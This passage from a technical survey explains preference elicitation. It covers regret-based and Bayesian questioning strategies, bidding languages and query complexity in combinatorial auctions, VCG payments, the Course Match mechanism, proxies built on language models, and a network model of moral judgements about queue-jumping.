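After a few such answers, the program has a set U of utility functions that are consistent with everything the user has said. It measures the risk of a recommendation in three steps. The pairwise regret of choosing x instead of x′ is the most the user could lose by that choice:

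R(x, x′, U) = max over u in U of [u(x′) − u(x)]

The maximum regret of x is its largest pairwise regret against any available alternative:

MR(x, U) = max over x′ of R(x, x′, U)

Minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret that any available alternative achieves:

MMR(U) = min over x of MR(x, U)

Suppose alternative A has a utility of 60–90, B of 50–70 and C of 20–80, and any combination of values within these intervals is possible. The pairwise regret of choosing A instead of C is 80 − 60 = 20, because C might be worth 80 and A only 60.

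| Choice | Regret against A | Regret against B | Regret against C | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| C | 70 | 50 | 0 | 70 |

The program would recommend A, at a risk of losing up to 20 points. If that is too much, it can ask whether C is worth at least 50. If the user says no, C can no longer beat A, and the maximum regret of A falls to 10 because B could still beat A by that much. Next, the program asks whether A is worth at least 70. If she says yes, the maximum regret is 0, because no utilities consistent with her answers make another alternative better than A. The program can then stop without determining whether A is worth 70 or 90, or whether C is worth 20 or 49.

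Some answers would have helped less. If C had turned out to be worth at least 50, the maximum regret of A would have stayed at 20, and the program would have had to ask about A next.

A program can also stop before regret reaches zero. *RIGA* (2023) combines regret-based questioning with a genetic algorithm and stops asking questions once minimax regret falls below a tolerance δ. If δ is 0, the result is the person's preferred solution. With a larger δ, the result may be worse than that solution, but by at most δ. The right tolerance depends on the decision, since a loss that hardly matters in a weekend car rental might be unacceptable in a house purchase.

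A known defect of minimax regret as a decision rule is that adding an alternative nobody chooses can change the recommendation. Suppose hotel X is worth 50–100 and hotel Y is worth 55–60. The maximum regret is 10 for X and 45 for Y, so the program recommends X. If a third hotel worth 0–120 becomes available, the maximum regret rises to 70 for X and 65 for Y, and the program switches to Y, although the ranges for X and Y have not changed. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge this problem and the common complaint that the rule is too cautious. They reply that regret here measures the program's uncertainty, which a few more questions can reduce. This is a good defence if the user keeps answering, but if she leaves early, the recommendation may still depend on alternatives she would never consider.

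### Choosing questions about 62 billion cars

Comparing every pair is easy with three alternatives but impossible in Boutilier and colleagues' car-rental test problem, which has about 62 billion combinations of features. GAI lets the program calculate regret term by term. If two cars have the same values for a group of features, that group's term adds nothing to their pairwise regret. Otherwise, it adds the rival's upper bound minus the recommended car's lower bound.

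The program also avoids comparing each car with every rival. It works as follows:

1. Start with a short list containing one arbitrary rival.
2. Find the car with the smallest maximum regret against the rivals on the list. Its regret is a lower bound on the true minimax regret.
3. Search all feasible cars for the rival that would cause the most regret for this choice, which gives an upper bound. If the two bounds are equal, stop. Otherwise, add that rival to the list and return to step 2.

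In the three-alternative example, starting from B, the program picks B, finds that A is its worst rival, switches to A, and then finds C. It ends up listing all three alternatives, but in the car-rental problem it needed only 63 rivals and took 15 seconds. For a house-buying problem with about 48 million combinations, it needed seven rivals and took half a second.

The simplest strategy for choosing the next question, "halve largest gap", asks about the midpoint of the widest interval. With n parameters and a total initial uncertainty of m, it brings minimax regret down to ε or less within n log₂(m/ε) questions. This guarantee is weak in practice, because with 150 parameters, cutting the bound to a tenth takes about 500 questions. The strategy also wastes questions. After the user says that C is worth less than 50, the intervals for A and C are both 30 points wide, so the program might ask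 about C again, even though C can no longer win.

The "current solution" strategy considers only the recommended alternative and the rival against which its regret is largest, and asks about the widest interval in either. In the example, it would ask about C first, as before, but then about A. A variant, the "optimistic-pessimistic" strategy, requires less computation. It considers the alternatives with the highest upper bound and the highest lower bound instead, so it can choose a question without calculating regret.

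Boutilier and colleagues tested these strategies on simulated users who always answered correctly, and averaged the results over 45 trials. In the car-rental problem, minimax regret started at about 18% of the utility of the best car. The current solution strategy reduced it to below 2% after 80 questions and almost to zero after 160. The paper gives the model 150 parameters in this experiment, but 435 when it first describes the problem. In the house-buying problem, with 160 parameters, regret fell from 40% to under 5% in about 120 questions. The strategy of halving the largest gap did poorly with cars because many of its questions concerned combinations that no available car has.

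In another strategy, the program asks whether the most promising alternative is worth more than the runner-up could possibly be, as it did when it asked whether A was worth at least 70. This works well with three separate alternatives. With dozens of terms, though, the program has to spread that threshold over many small questions, and in these experiments it made hardly any progress.

These experiments used only bound queries and assumed that the terms' scales were comparable, as they would be if users gave every value in money. In later regret experiments, Braziunas and Boutilier dropped that assumption and compared every kind of question except anchor comparisons. They used a 378-parameter version of the car problem and a database of 186 apartments. In the car problem, local bound queries helped reduce minimax regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions. Local comparisons were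 useful for about the first ten questions but did worse after that. Only the strategies that included global questions reached zero regret. For many purposes, a system could therefore ask easy questions about small groups of features and keep the harder global questions for users who want a guarantee.

A comparison can still be efficient if the program picks the pair well. Boutilier and colleagues suggest asking the user to compare the recommended alternative with its worst rival. In the example, learning that the user prefers A to C lowers the maximum regret of A to 10, and the user doesn't have to consider any numbers. They expected this approach to do well but did not test it in that paper.

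### Starting from probabilities

Minimax regret guards equally against every utility function in U. A Bayesian program instead starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the user's possible utilities, and updates it after each answer. It recommends the alternative with the highest expected utility.

If the utilities in the example are equally likely to lie anywhere in their intervals, the expected values are 75 for A, 60 for B and 50 for C, so the program recommends A, as before. The maximum regret is 20, but the average loss from choosing A immediately, compared with choosing after learning all three utilities, is only about 0.95 points. The loss is large only if C's utility is near the top of its range and A's is near the bottom. If answering a question takes effort worth more than 0.95 points to the user, the program should not ask any questions.

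Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr proposed in 2000 that a program should choose questions by their expected value of information, or EVOI. This is the expected improvement in the recommendation once the user has answered:

EVOI(q) = Σ over answers r of P(r | q) × max over x of E[u(x) | r] − max over x of E[u(x)]

On this measure, asking whether C is worth at least 50 has no value. A yes raises the expected utility of C to 65, which is still less than 75, so the program recommends A either way. The best yes-or-no question about a single utility is whether C is worth more than 75. The chance of a yes is only 1 in 12, but a yes would change the recommendation and gain 2.5 points on average, so the question is worth about 0.21 points.

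Looking only one question ahead can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Asking whether A is worth less than 70 has no value on its own, and neither does asking whether C is worth more than 70. Together they are worth about 0.56 points, because if both answers are yes, switching to C gains 10 points on average. Craig Boutilier's 2002 formulation takes such sequences into account by treating elicitation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model for planning when part of the situation is hidden. The hidden part is the user's utility function, the actions are questions and final recommendations, and each question carries a penalty. An optimal plan would weigh every sequence of questions against the effort it takes, but computing one is extremely hard.

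Braziunas and Boutilier therefore looked one question ahead in their Bayesian experiments on the car-rental problem. The initial recommendation was about 13% worse than the best car with uniform priors and about 2% worse with bell-shaped priors. Choosing questions by expected value of information (EVOI) at least halved this error within 50 questions, while choosing them at random reduced it by at most a fifth in 100. But after 20 to 30 questions on average, no single question had any expected value, and the program began choosing at random. A sensible system would check whether a combination of questions might still help before stopping at that point.

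A Bayesian program also needs a response model, an assumption about how likely each answer is given the user's true utilities. A common choice is the logit model, which is called the Bradley–Terry model when it describes comparisons of two items:

P(user picks x over x′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ[u(x) − u(x′)]))

The number γ sets how reliable the user is. If γ is 0.1, she picks the better of two alternatives 73% of the time when they are 10 points apart, and 95% of the time when they are 30 points apart. Most of her mistakes therefore occur in close decisions, where the worse alternative is only slightly worse. The model is a better fit for a user who hesitates between similar cars than for one who has misunderstood the question.

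It is often more natural to show the user several alternatives and ask which she likes best. The number of possible sets is enormous, but Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier found a shortcut in 2010. If the user always picks her favourite, the best set to offer as final recommendations is also the best set to ask about. Any set of alternatives can be turned into a set of recommendations by replacing each item with what the program would recommend after the user picked it. If she could choose freely from this new set, she would do at least as well on average as by answering the original question and accepting the program's recommendation, so no question can beat the best set of recommendations.

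In the example, the best pair to offer is A and C, and whichever she prefers has an expected utility of 75.74. Asking her to compare them is thus worth 0.74 points, more than three times as much as the best question about a single utility. With logit answers, the result holds only approximately, but Viappiani and Boutilier proved a limit on the loss.

### Wrong answers, wrong priors and waiting time

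A wrong answer can make a regret guarantee false without any warning. Suppose A is really worth 65, B 55 and C 78, but the user misreads the first question and says that C is worth less than 50. She then answers correctly that A is worth less than 70 and B less than 60. The program calculates a maximum regret of zero and recommends A, which is worth 13 points less than C. No contradiction exposes the mistake, because the program asks only questions to which either answer is consistent with her earlier ones. Boutilier and colleagues mention this property as a convenience, since it prevents users from contradicting themselves.

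A Bayesian program can recover from a wrong answer if its response model allows for errors. If it assumes that 10% of answers are wrong, then after the same mistake it still assigns a 10% probability to C being worth more than 50, and later answers in favour of C can raise that figure. This works only if the errors are roughly independent. If the user misunderstands what C is, she will give the same wrong answer each time, and the program will become more confident in it. Bayesian methods also don't always allow for errors. Braziunas and Boutilier's Bayesian experiments, for example, assumed perfect answers and left errors for future work.

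A bad prior can keep the program from asking a useful question. If the program is almost certain from the start that C is worth about 50, it will assign no value to asking about C and may never learn that this user loves it. A regret-based program would keep asking, because C could still be worth up to 80. Its intervals can also be wrong, and the guarantee fails if C is really worth 95. But wide intervals are usually easier to justify than a complete probability distribution, which has to come from earlier users, an expert or, more recently, a language model. Braziunas and Boutilier drew their simulated users from the same priors that the program used, so their results don't measure the effect of a wrong prior.

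Boutilier and colleagues also report that some procurement clients objected to recommendations that were only good on average. They wanted a limit on how much more money they might have saved with a different choice. A program can combine the two approaches by using probability to choose its questions and regret to decide what to recommend and when to stop. Boutilier and colleagues credit this combination to Wang and Boutilier's *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*.

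Both approaches are fast enough for some interactive uses. *Using and Learning GAI-Decompositions for Representing Ordinal Rankings* gives typical limits for online recommendation of a quarter of a second per interaction and 20 minutes per session. In the car-rental problem, on the computers of the time, the current solution strategy took 83 seconds per question. Stopping the calculation after five seconds did not make the questions worse. The optimistic-pessimistic strategy took 0.1 seconds per question, not counting its occasional checks on whether to stop. Braziunas and Boutilier's Bayesian method took about one second, partly because each answer limits a single local score, which keeps the probabilities simple. A comparison would link two scores and make the update harder.

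The user's time is a tighter limit. Answering 160 questions in 20 minutes leaves 7.5 seconds for each, which is very little time to choose between a partially specified car and a gamble.

In 2010, Braziunas and Boutilier tested regret-based elicitation on 40 users of UTPref, a system that helped students find rental accommodation. They found that it was effective and that users understood and accepted the idea of minimax regret. They also found that simple questions with no precise meaning in a GAI model worked as well as the precisely defined local ones. Making a question mathematically correct therefore doesn't necessarily produce better answers, perhaps because users don't keep every condition in mind when they reply.

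## Bidding languages in auctions and course allocation

In an auction or a course-registration system, each person's answers affect what everyone gets, so one person's mistake or lie can leave others worse off. This differs from an apartment finder, where a student's answers affect only her own choice.

A combinatorial auction sells several items at once and lets people bid on bundles of them. *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* (Blum, Jackson and colleagues, 2004) uses shoes to illustrate why this is useful. A left shoe and a right shoe are complements, worth far more together than separately. Two pairs of shoes are substitutes for a buyer who needs only one pair, so together they are worth less than the sum of their separate values. The usual aim is to divide the items to maximise social welfare, the sum of the values that bidders place on what they receive. Valuing every bundle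 separately becomes impractical as the number of items grows, so auctions need a compact language for bids.

### OR bids and XOR bids

In the two basic bidding languages, a bidder submits a list of atomic bids, each consisting of a bundle and the amount she would pay for it. With OR bids, she is willing to buy any number of the listed bundles, as long as they don't overlap, and to pay the sum of their prices. With XOR bids, she wants at most one of them. If w(B) is the amount listed for bundle B, the value of a set of items S is

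OR: v(S) = the largest total of w(B) over any non-overlapping listed bundles inside S

XOR: v(S) = the largest w(B) of any single listed bundle inside S

Suppose a bidder lists $100 for a red bicycle and $80 for a blue one. The pair is valued at $180 if the bids are joined by OR, and at $100 if they are joined by XOR. XOR is right if she can only ride one.

An OR bidder can't correct the $180 by adding a bid of $100 for both bicycles, because the rule takes the largest total. OR bids can't express substitutes, because under the rule two separate bundles are always worth at least the sum of their values together. *Applying Learning Algorithms to Preference Elicitation* (Lahaie and Parkes, 2004) explains that XOR bids can express substitutes, along with every other valuation in which an extra item never lowers the value of a bundle. This condition is called free disposal because it holds whenever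 people can throw away what they don't want.

XOR can require a very long list of bids, though. A bidder who values each of 20 items at $1, and any bundle at the sum, needs only 20 OR bids but 1,048,575 XOR bids, because every bundle is worth more than any smaller bundle inside it and so needs its own bid. A bidder who wants just one of the 20 items and doesn't care which needs only 20 XOR bids. By contrast, the earlier language with a coefficient for each set of goods is short for the first bidder and long for the second.

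Some simple preferences take a long list of bids to express in all of these languages. A bidder who is satisfied with any ten of the 20 items needs 184,756 XOR bids, one for each set of ten. Lahaie and Parkes note that combining OR and XOR doesn't solve this problem, but that a bidder can state this preference in one line in a language with threshold rules.

OR* extends OR with imaginary items so that bidders can express substitutes. The cyclist can bid $100 for the red bicycle plus an imaginary token and $80 for the blue bicycle plus the same token. Only one token exists, so she can't win both bids. However, computing the value of even a single bundle from OR* bids is NP-hard.

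### Asking about values and prices

An auctioneer can ask value queries (how much is this bundle worth to you?) and demand queries (what would you buy at these prices?) instead of requiring a full list of bids.

Suppose Ann and Ben want a tent, a stove and a lamp. Ann values them at $40, $20 and $10, and any bundle at the sum of its items' values. Ben values the tent and stove at $70 together but at only $15 each on their own, and the lamp adds $5 to any bundle. The program has been given the fact that Ann's values add up, but no information about Ben's.

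1. It asks Ann three value queries and learns her three numbers.
2. It uses them as prices in a demand query to Ben: if the tent cost $40, the stove $20 and the lamp $10, what would you buy?
3. Ben chooses the tent and stove, which are worth $10 more to him than they cost. The lamp would cost $10 and add only $5.
4. Ben gets the tent and stove, and Ann gets the lamp, for a total value of $80.

No other division gives a larger total, because Ann loses exactly an item's price when Ben takes it. The bundle that gives Ben the largest surplus therefore also gives the largest total. The method doesn't require knowing what Ben would pay for the lamp alone or for all three items. Blum and colleagues credit it to Noam Nisan. It takes 21 questions for 20 items, however complicated Ben's preferences are.

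### Finding the best division without learning everything

Blum and colleagues connect auctions with the theory of query learning. Each item is a yes-or-no feature, each bundle is an example, and a bidder's valuation is the function to learn, so a value query is a membership query. But the auctioneer needs only the best way to divide the items, not the whole function. If a collector would pay $100 for a complete set and at most $50 for any part of it, and her only rival would pay at most $50 even for the whole set, the auctioneer can give her everything and stop asking questions.

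Finding the best division can take far fewer queries than learning the bidders' preferences exactly. Suppose there are two bidders and 20 items, and each bidder is satisfied with any bundle of at least a certain size, except for one particular bundle of exactly that size. A program may need at least 167,960 value queries to learn one bidder's preferences exactly, because it has to search for the exception. It needs at most nine to find the best division. It works out the first bidder's minimum size and finds two bundles of that size that satisfy him. If giving him one of them leaves the second bidder unsatisfied, the program gives the first bidder the other bundle instead. The second bidder has only one exception, so if he is still unsatisfied, no division satisfies both.

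Elicitation is also easy when people want only small bundles. If two bidders each need at most three items, the program can toss a coin for each item to decide who gets it. At most six tosses have to come out right for both bidders to get the bundles they would receive in the best division, so each attempt has at least a 1 in 64 chance of success. With 300 random divisions and two value queries for each, the program has about a 99% chance of finding the best one, however many items there are. Blum and colleagues also give a version that doesn't rely on chance, using universal sets, which also appear in the methods for learning CP-nets.

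In their hard case, the bidders' preferences have short descriptions but the bundles are large. There are 900 items in a grid of 30 rows and 30 columns. One bidder is happy with any complete row, and the other with any complete column. Every row shares an item with every column, so these bundles alone can't satisfy both bidders. A coin toss then labels each item heads or tails. The first bidder is also happy with the set of all the heads, and the second with the set of all the tails. Dividing the items this way satisfies both, but the program isn't given the results of the tosses.

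The first bidder is sure to accept any bundle that contains a complete row, so a value query to him is informative only if the bundle lacks at least one item from every row. He will accept such a bundle only if all the missing items are tails, which has a chance of at most 1 in 2³⁰. On average, the program therefore needs more than 500 million value queries, although a list of 31 bundles fully describes each bidder's preferences. Demand queries with a price for each item help, but the proven minimum is still about 17 million.

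### Turning a learning algorithm into an auction

Lahaie and Parkes allow more powerful demand queries, which can set a separate price for each bundle and charge different bidders different prices. With these, they can convert any algorithm that learns from membership and equivalence queries into one that elicits preferences for an auction:

1. Run a learning algorithm for each bidder, answering its membership queries with value queries, until every algorithm either needs an equivalence query or has finished.
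2. Find the best division according to the current models, along with prices at which each bidder should, according to her model, want the bundle assigned to her.
3. Show each bidder her bundle and the prices, and ask whether she would rather buy something else.
4. If everyone is satisfied, stop. Otherwise, take a bidder who named a different bundle and ask her for the value of both bundles.

At least one of the two values in step 4 must differ from her model, because if the model had both right, she would have been satisfied with the assigned bundle at those prices. The algorithm can use a bundle that the model got wrong as a counterexample and continue learning. If everyone is satisfied in step 4, the division is the best possible, even if the models are still wrong about many other bundles.

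XOR bids are simple to learn this way. Suppose a bidder would pay $70 for the tent and stove, and nothing for any bundle that lacks one of them. The program's model values every bundle at zero, but the program discovers that she values the tent, stove and lamp at $70. It then asks about the bundle without each item in turn. It drops the lamp because removing it doesn't change the value, and keeps the stove and tent because removing either reduces the value to zero. The tent and stove at $70 are therefore one of her atomic bids. With t atomic bids and m items, the algorithm needs at most t + 1 equivalence queries and t × m membership queries.

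In the grid example, this comes to about 28,000 value queries for each bidder, plus a few dozen demand queries. That is far fewer than 17 million, but still more than any person would answer. Lahaie and Parkes also convert an algorithm for the language with a coefficient for each set of goods. For the bidder who values 20 items at $1 each, it is guaranteed to need at most 92,230 membership queries, although 20 would be enough if her values were known to be additive. A polynomial limit on the number of questions therefore doesn't make a method practical for human bidders.

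Demand queries are also hard to answer because prices for every bundle can amount to a copy of the program's current model of the bidder. Checking them is then almost the same task as answering an equivalence query, and it is doubtful that people can do this, as Alanazi and colleagues argued about CP-nets. A bidder can look for a better bundle, but if she misses one, the program will stop too early.

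### How much bidders must communicate

Better questions cannot remove the difficulty altogether. Nisan and Segal (2003), in *The Communication Requirements of Efficient Allocations and Supporting Lindahl Prices*, prove that any procedure that finds an efficient division must also find prices that support it. At these prices, nobody would rather have a different bundle, so the prices must cover every bundle, not just the ones people receive. In the worst case, dividing 20 items between two bidders requires 1,048,575 prices.

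Nisan and Segal show that communication still grows exponentially if the auctioneer accepts less than full efficiency and only wants a guarantee of doing better than selling all the items as a single bundle. Full efficiency also requires exponential communication when each extra item adds less value the more items a bidder already has.

These results hold for any kind of question, including an open conversation. They are consistent with Lahaie and Parkes's limits because those limits depend on the length of each bidder's valuation in the chosen language, and Nisan and Segal's worst cases are valuations with no short description.

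Hudson and Sandholm report more optimistic results in *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions*. In every elicitation scheme they studied, the share of the full information that the auctioneer had to collect shrank towards zero as the number of items grew. But the full amount doubles with each added item, so even a tiny share can require a great many questions.

### Paying people to tell the truth

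So far, everyone has answered honestly. If Ben had to pay whatever he said the tent and stove were worth, he would do better to say $61 than $70. He would still win them, because $61 plus Ann's $10 for the lamp is more than the $70 that all three items are worth to her, and he would save $9.

Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments remove this temptation by charging each bidder for the loss he causes the others. Ann would get all three items, worth $70 to her, if Ben were absent, but with him there she gets only the lamp, worth $10. Ben therefore pays $60, whether he says $61 or $70, and gains $10. If he says $55, Ann gets everything and he gains nothing. If he exaggerates by saying the lamp adds $20, he wins all three items but pays $70 for things he values at $75, so he gains only $5.

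Ann pays $5 because without her Ben would get all three items, which he values at $75, instead of only the tent and stove, which he values at $70. To calculate this, the program has to ask Ben two value queries, one for each bundle.

Blum and colleagues explain that with these payments, each bidder does best by answering every question truthfully if the others do too. This guarantee requires the program to find the exact best division. If the program stops at a good approximation, a bidder might gain by steering it towards a different approximate answer. Lahaie and Parkes leave incentives for later work. They also mention that a bidder's values may be useful to her competitors, which gives her a reason for secrecy that payments within one auction don't remove.

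People do not always follow such incentives. An online experiment studied 1,714 medical students who had just taken part in the match that assigns them to hospitals. In a similar task, 23% misrepresented their preferences, although the rules rewarded honesty. Some false answers therefore come from misunderstanding the rules, and better incentives alone won't prevent them.

### What students can tell Course Match

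Universities face a similar problem when they assign places in popular courses, but they usually don't want to sell them for money. The mechanism behind Course Match, called approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes (A-CEEI), gives students nearly equal budgets of artificial money. It then looks for course prices at which each student can have the best schedule she can afford without too many students in any course.

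In effect, the computer uses each student's report to answer demand queries instead of asking the student. If the report is wrong, the computer spends her budget on the wrong schedule. She has little reason to lie, because at given prices a truthful report gets her the best schedule she can afford. A false report could help her only by changing the prices, and one student among hundreds has little effect on them.

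A student describes her preferences by giving each course a base value from 0 to 100, and she can add an adjustment from −200 to 200 for any pair of courses. The value of a schedule is the sum of its base values and adjustments. This is the language of weighted goals from the hiring example, restricted to single features and pairs. If accounting is worth 80 and finance 70, but the two overlap, she can subtract 40 for the pair, so both together are worth 110. An adjustment of −200 is enough to cancel the base values of any two courses, so it effectively rules out taking both.

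If a school offers 25 courses and each student takes five, there are 53,130 possible schedules. The language describes them with 25 base values and up to 300 adjustments for pairs of courses, most of which a student can leave at zero. She can't enter an adjustment for three courses at once. Suppose three courses together earn a certificate worth 30 points to her, while any two of them earn nothing. She can add 10 points to each pair, which gives the right total for all three, but a schedule with only two of the courses is then overvalued by 10 points.

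Even without adjustments, a student has to choose her numbers carefully. If she gives four courses 100, 65, 60 and 20 points, she implies that the second and third together, worth 125, are better than the first and fourth, worth 120. Lowering the second course to 55 points would make the first and fourth the better pair, but it would also put the second course below the third. She may be sure of her favourite course without having thought about trade-offs like this.

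### Comparing reports with choices

Budish and Kessler (2022), in *Can Market Participants Report Their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, tested whether students could use this kind of language well enough for A-CEEI to work. They asked 132 MBA students at the Wharton School about their real preferences over courses. Most market design experiments instead assign participants artificial values and pay them based on those values, which makes mistakes easy to detect but removes the difficulty of working out one's own preferences. The Wharton students reported values and adjustments, then chose directly between pairs of complete schedules.

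About 16% of these choices contradicted the student's own report. The students had more trouble expressing how strong their preferences were than ranking courses. Their mistakes noticeably reduced the mechanism's benefits but didn't eliminate them. Overall, the students preferred their A-CEEI schedules to those from the school's existing auction, in which they bid points for courses, and they envied other students' schedules less. Wharton later adopted the new mechanism.

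In the experiment, a student's direct choice between schedules counts as better evidence of what she wants than her report, which is reasonable because she will have to take a whole schedule. But two schedules can differ in several courses, so comparing them is also hard, and some of the contradictions may come from mistakes in the choices rather than the reports.

Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation*, use such comparisons to repair the reports. After a student has entered her values, their system repeatedly picks two schedules for her and asks which she prefers. Her answer can reveal an error without her having to find the wrong number. If one schedule is worth 310 points according to her report and another is worth 290, but she chooses the second, her reported values must be off by at least 20 points in total across the courses and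 adjustments that differ between the two schedules.

In computational experiments based on real-world data, ten comparisons per student raised average utility by 7–11% and the utility of the worst-off student by 17–29%. These gains were not measured on students using the system, so they depend on how well the simulation reproduces the mistakes real students make and how carefully they would answer ten more questions.

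### Language models as bidders' proxies

People can describe their preferences much more easily in ordinary language than in XOR bids. In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) give each bidder a proxy, a program that questions her and submits XOR bids for her. They compare several proxies based on a large language model with one that uses Lahaie and Parkes's method for learning XOR bids.

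A language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated all 27 bidders in the experiments and also ran the proxies. The bidders competed in groups of three in auctions of six items, such as electric scooters or jars of jam. For each bidder, the model first wrote a description of her tastes, including dollar values for some bundles, and then used it to value all 64 possible bundles. The bidder's later answers to value and demand queries were based on these fixed values.

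The table below shows the average number of interactions the proxies needed with each bidder before the auction reached 75% of the maximum social welfare.

| Proxy | Interactions |
|---|---|
| Standard method for learning XOR bids | 10 |
| Language model chooses value and demand queries | About 10 |
| Language model also estimates the values of other bundles | 4 |
| Same, with one open question at the start | 2 |

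The improvement came from using the language model to guess the values of bundles the bidder had not been asked about. For instance, someone who wants a tablet computer will probably pay more for it with a stylus. These guesses can be too high, which could make a bidder pay more than a bundle is worth to her, so the proxy reduces each guess by a quarter. Letting the language model choose the questions made almost no difference.

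Guessing is less useful when the aim is to learn bidders' exact values. Huang and colleagues also built a hybrid that starts with the language model, switches to the standard method after ten rounds and gradually phases out the model's guesses. The hybrid approximated the bidders' values better during the first 50 interactions, but the standard method reached the exact values about ten steps sooner.

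These results probably overstate the language model's performance. The same model simulated both the bidder and her proxy, so the proxy's guesses about which items go together came from the same source as the bidder's tastes. Huang and colleagues checked that a model from another company, Gemini 1.5 Flash, assigned broadly similar values when given the same descriptions. This shows that the descriptions are clear, but not that real bidders have such tidy preferences or would describe them so fully in reply to one open question. Huang and colleagues propose experiments with human bidders as a next step.

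*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to course assignment. A student describes what she wants in ordinary language, and a language model answers comparisons for her. They report better allocations and less mental effort for the participants. But the users were again simulated, as Huang and colleagues point out, so the claim about mental effort is untested. Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues expect careful study before anyone deploys such a system.

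Proxies also bring back the problem of honesty. Huang and colleagues assume that bidders tell their proxies the truth, but their auction doesn't use VCG payments. It sets each bidder's prices equal to the values her proxy has reported, so a bidder whose proxy reports her values exactly pays everything her bundle is worth to her and gains nothing. She would do better to understate her values. With numerical bids, a researcher can list the possible lies and check whether any would benefit the bidder. Huang and colleagues note that with free conversation it is hard even to define a profitable lie. They suggest that this may discourage manipulation, but a bidder doesn't need a formal definition to understate her interest in an item.

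## Moral judgements about queue-jumping in a preference network

Some researchers treat moral judgements as people's preferences about what others may do, rather than about what they want for themselves, as when a student ranks course schedules. In *When is it acceptable to break the rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024) studied the rule against jumping a queue and tried to use an extended CP-net to capture the exceptions people allow.

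In 2020 they recruited 407 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that offers small paid tasks, and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read about one of three queues: a deli (12 scenarios), a bathroom (seven) or airport security (six). In one scenario, a customer eating soup at the deli has dropped his spoon. Participants answered yes or no to whether it was OK for him to ask the cashier for a new one without waiting in line.

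### Why a simple rule fails

The table gives the share of participants who accepted queue-jumping in 14 of the 25 scenarios. The third column shows whether Awad and colleagues classed the person as wanting the queue's main service, such as buying something at the deli.

| Queue | Reason for jumping it | Main service? | Accepted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deli | Diabetic who urgently needs sugar | Yes | 89% |
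| Deli | Technician with questions about the broken oven | No | 88% |
| Deli | Dropped spoon | No | 85% |
| Deli | Refill of tap water | No | 56% |
| Deli | Questions about next week's catering order | No | 31% |
| Deli | Another soda | Yes | 31% |
| Deli | Sandwich | Yes | 21% |
| Bathroom | About to vomit | Yes | 86% |
| Bathroom | Jacket left inside | No | 80% |
| Bathroom | Washing hands | No | 46% |
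| Bathroom | Using the toilet | Yes | 25% |
| Airport | Flight leaves in 20 minutes | Yes | 59% |
| Airport | Jacket left at check-in | No | 50% |
| Airport | Flight leaves in three hours | Yes | 19% |

These rates come from the paper's appendix, which apparently records "not OK" as 1, because only that reading matches the order of the scenarios in the paper's chart. The fractions imply about 400 respondents, so the appendix seems to include people who failed the attention check.

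If everyone followed the rule "never jump the queue", all the rates would be near zero. Awad and colleagues also consider a rule that people may jump the queue only if they don't want its main service. This rule fails in two cases, because most participants would let the diabetic buy something first, and most would make the catering customer wait although he isn't buying anything. By the appendix's figures, the rule predicts 56% of individual answers, while always guessing "OK" predicts 58%. Delay doesn't explain the pattern either. As Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) point out in a preprint of *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, ordering a soda might hold up the queue no longer than asking for tap water.

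Awad and colleagues take the graded rates as a first hint that people don't use a simple rule. The rates alone are weak evidence for this, because a group whose members each follow a different rigid rule would also produce graded rates.

### Ratings of welfare and "what if everyone did this?"

Participants also rated each scenario on seven scales. On five, they rated how much better or worse off each of these would be, from −50 to 50: the whole queue, the first person in it, someone in the middle, the last person, and the queue-jumper. On another, they rated how people would fare if everyone in the same situation jumped the queue. On the last, they rated how likely the scenario was, from 0 to 100.

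The question about everyone doing the same is a test for universalisation, which resembles Kant's test of whether one could will that everybody act in the same way. Awad and colleagues connect universalisation with contractualism, the view that morality rests on rules people could agree to for their mutual benefit. If a person could grant the same exception to everybody, the others could presumably agree to that exception.

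The worse the ratings, the less often participants accepted queue-jumping, and the universalisation rating correlated most strongly with the verdict. The ratings for people at different places in the queue were so similar that asking about all of them added little. These correlations don't show that the ratings led to the verdicts, because the same person gave both, and someone who already disapproves of an act may rate its consequences as worse.

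Awad and colleagues tested whether reflection changes people's verdicts by having half the participants rate every scenario before judging any of them, while the other half gave their verdicts first. They found no significant difference in any of the 25 scenarios, and suggest that people had already evaluated the scenarios in their heads when they gave a verdict. But only about 65 people judged each scenario in each order, so the study could detect only large effects. For example, a difference of 14 percentage points in acceptance of the catering customer was not significant. The researchers also used a test meant for paired answers, although the two groups were different people. An unpaired test on the appendix's figures finds no significant differences either.

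### Adding scenarios and evaluations to a CP-net

A CP-net ranks combinations of feature values, but a verdict on queue-jumping depends on circumstances that the person judging doesn't choose. In an example from Awad and colleagues, John never lets anyone ahead of him at airport security. Elsewhere he lets people in if he is on time but not if he is late. The place is therefore a parent of his decision, but filling in a table for the place would mean asking John whether he prefers airports to other places, which would be an odd question.

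Awad and colleagues' SEP-nets have three kinds of variable:

- Scenario variables describe the circumstances, here the place and the reason for jumping the queue. They have no parents and no preference tables.
- Evaluation variables hold estimates, such as how badly the last person in the queue would be affected. They can depend on scenario variables and on each other, and a function supplies their values.
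- Preference variables have the usual tables and can depend on variables of all three kinds.

A SEP-net compares two alternatives only if they share a scenario and their evaluation variables have the values that the functions supply. The CP-net formed by the preference variables then ranks them. Alternatives in different scenarios are incomparable, so the network does not rank a delay at the deli against one at the airport.

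The design follows dual-process theories, which distinguish fast, rule-based thinking from slow deliberation. A direct arrow from the place to the verdict represents a fast rule such as "never at the airport". A path through the evaluation variables represents deliberation about whether to make an exception.

Awad and colleagues used statistical tests to decide which arrows to draw. Verdicts at the airport differed from those in the other two queues, so the network has a direct arrow from place to verdict. However, the reasons for jumping the queue were also different in the airport scenarios, which could account for some of the difference. The closest match is the forgotten jacket, which 80% accepted as a reason at the bathroom and 50% at the airport, but the two cases still differ because the airport passenger had left the jacket at another counter.

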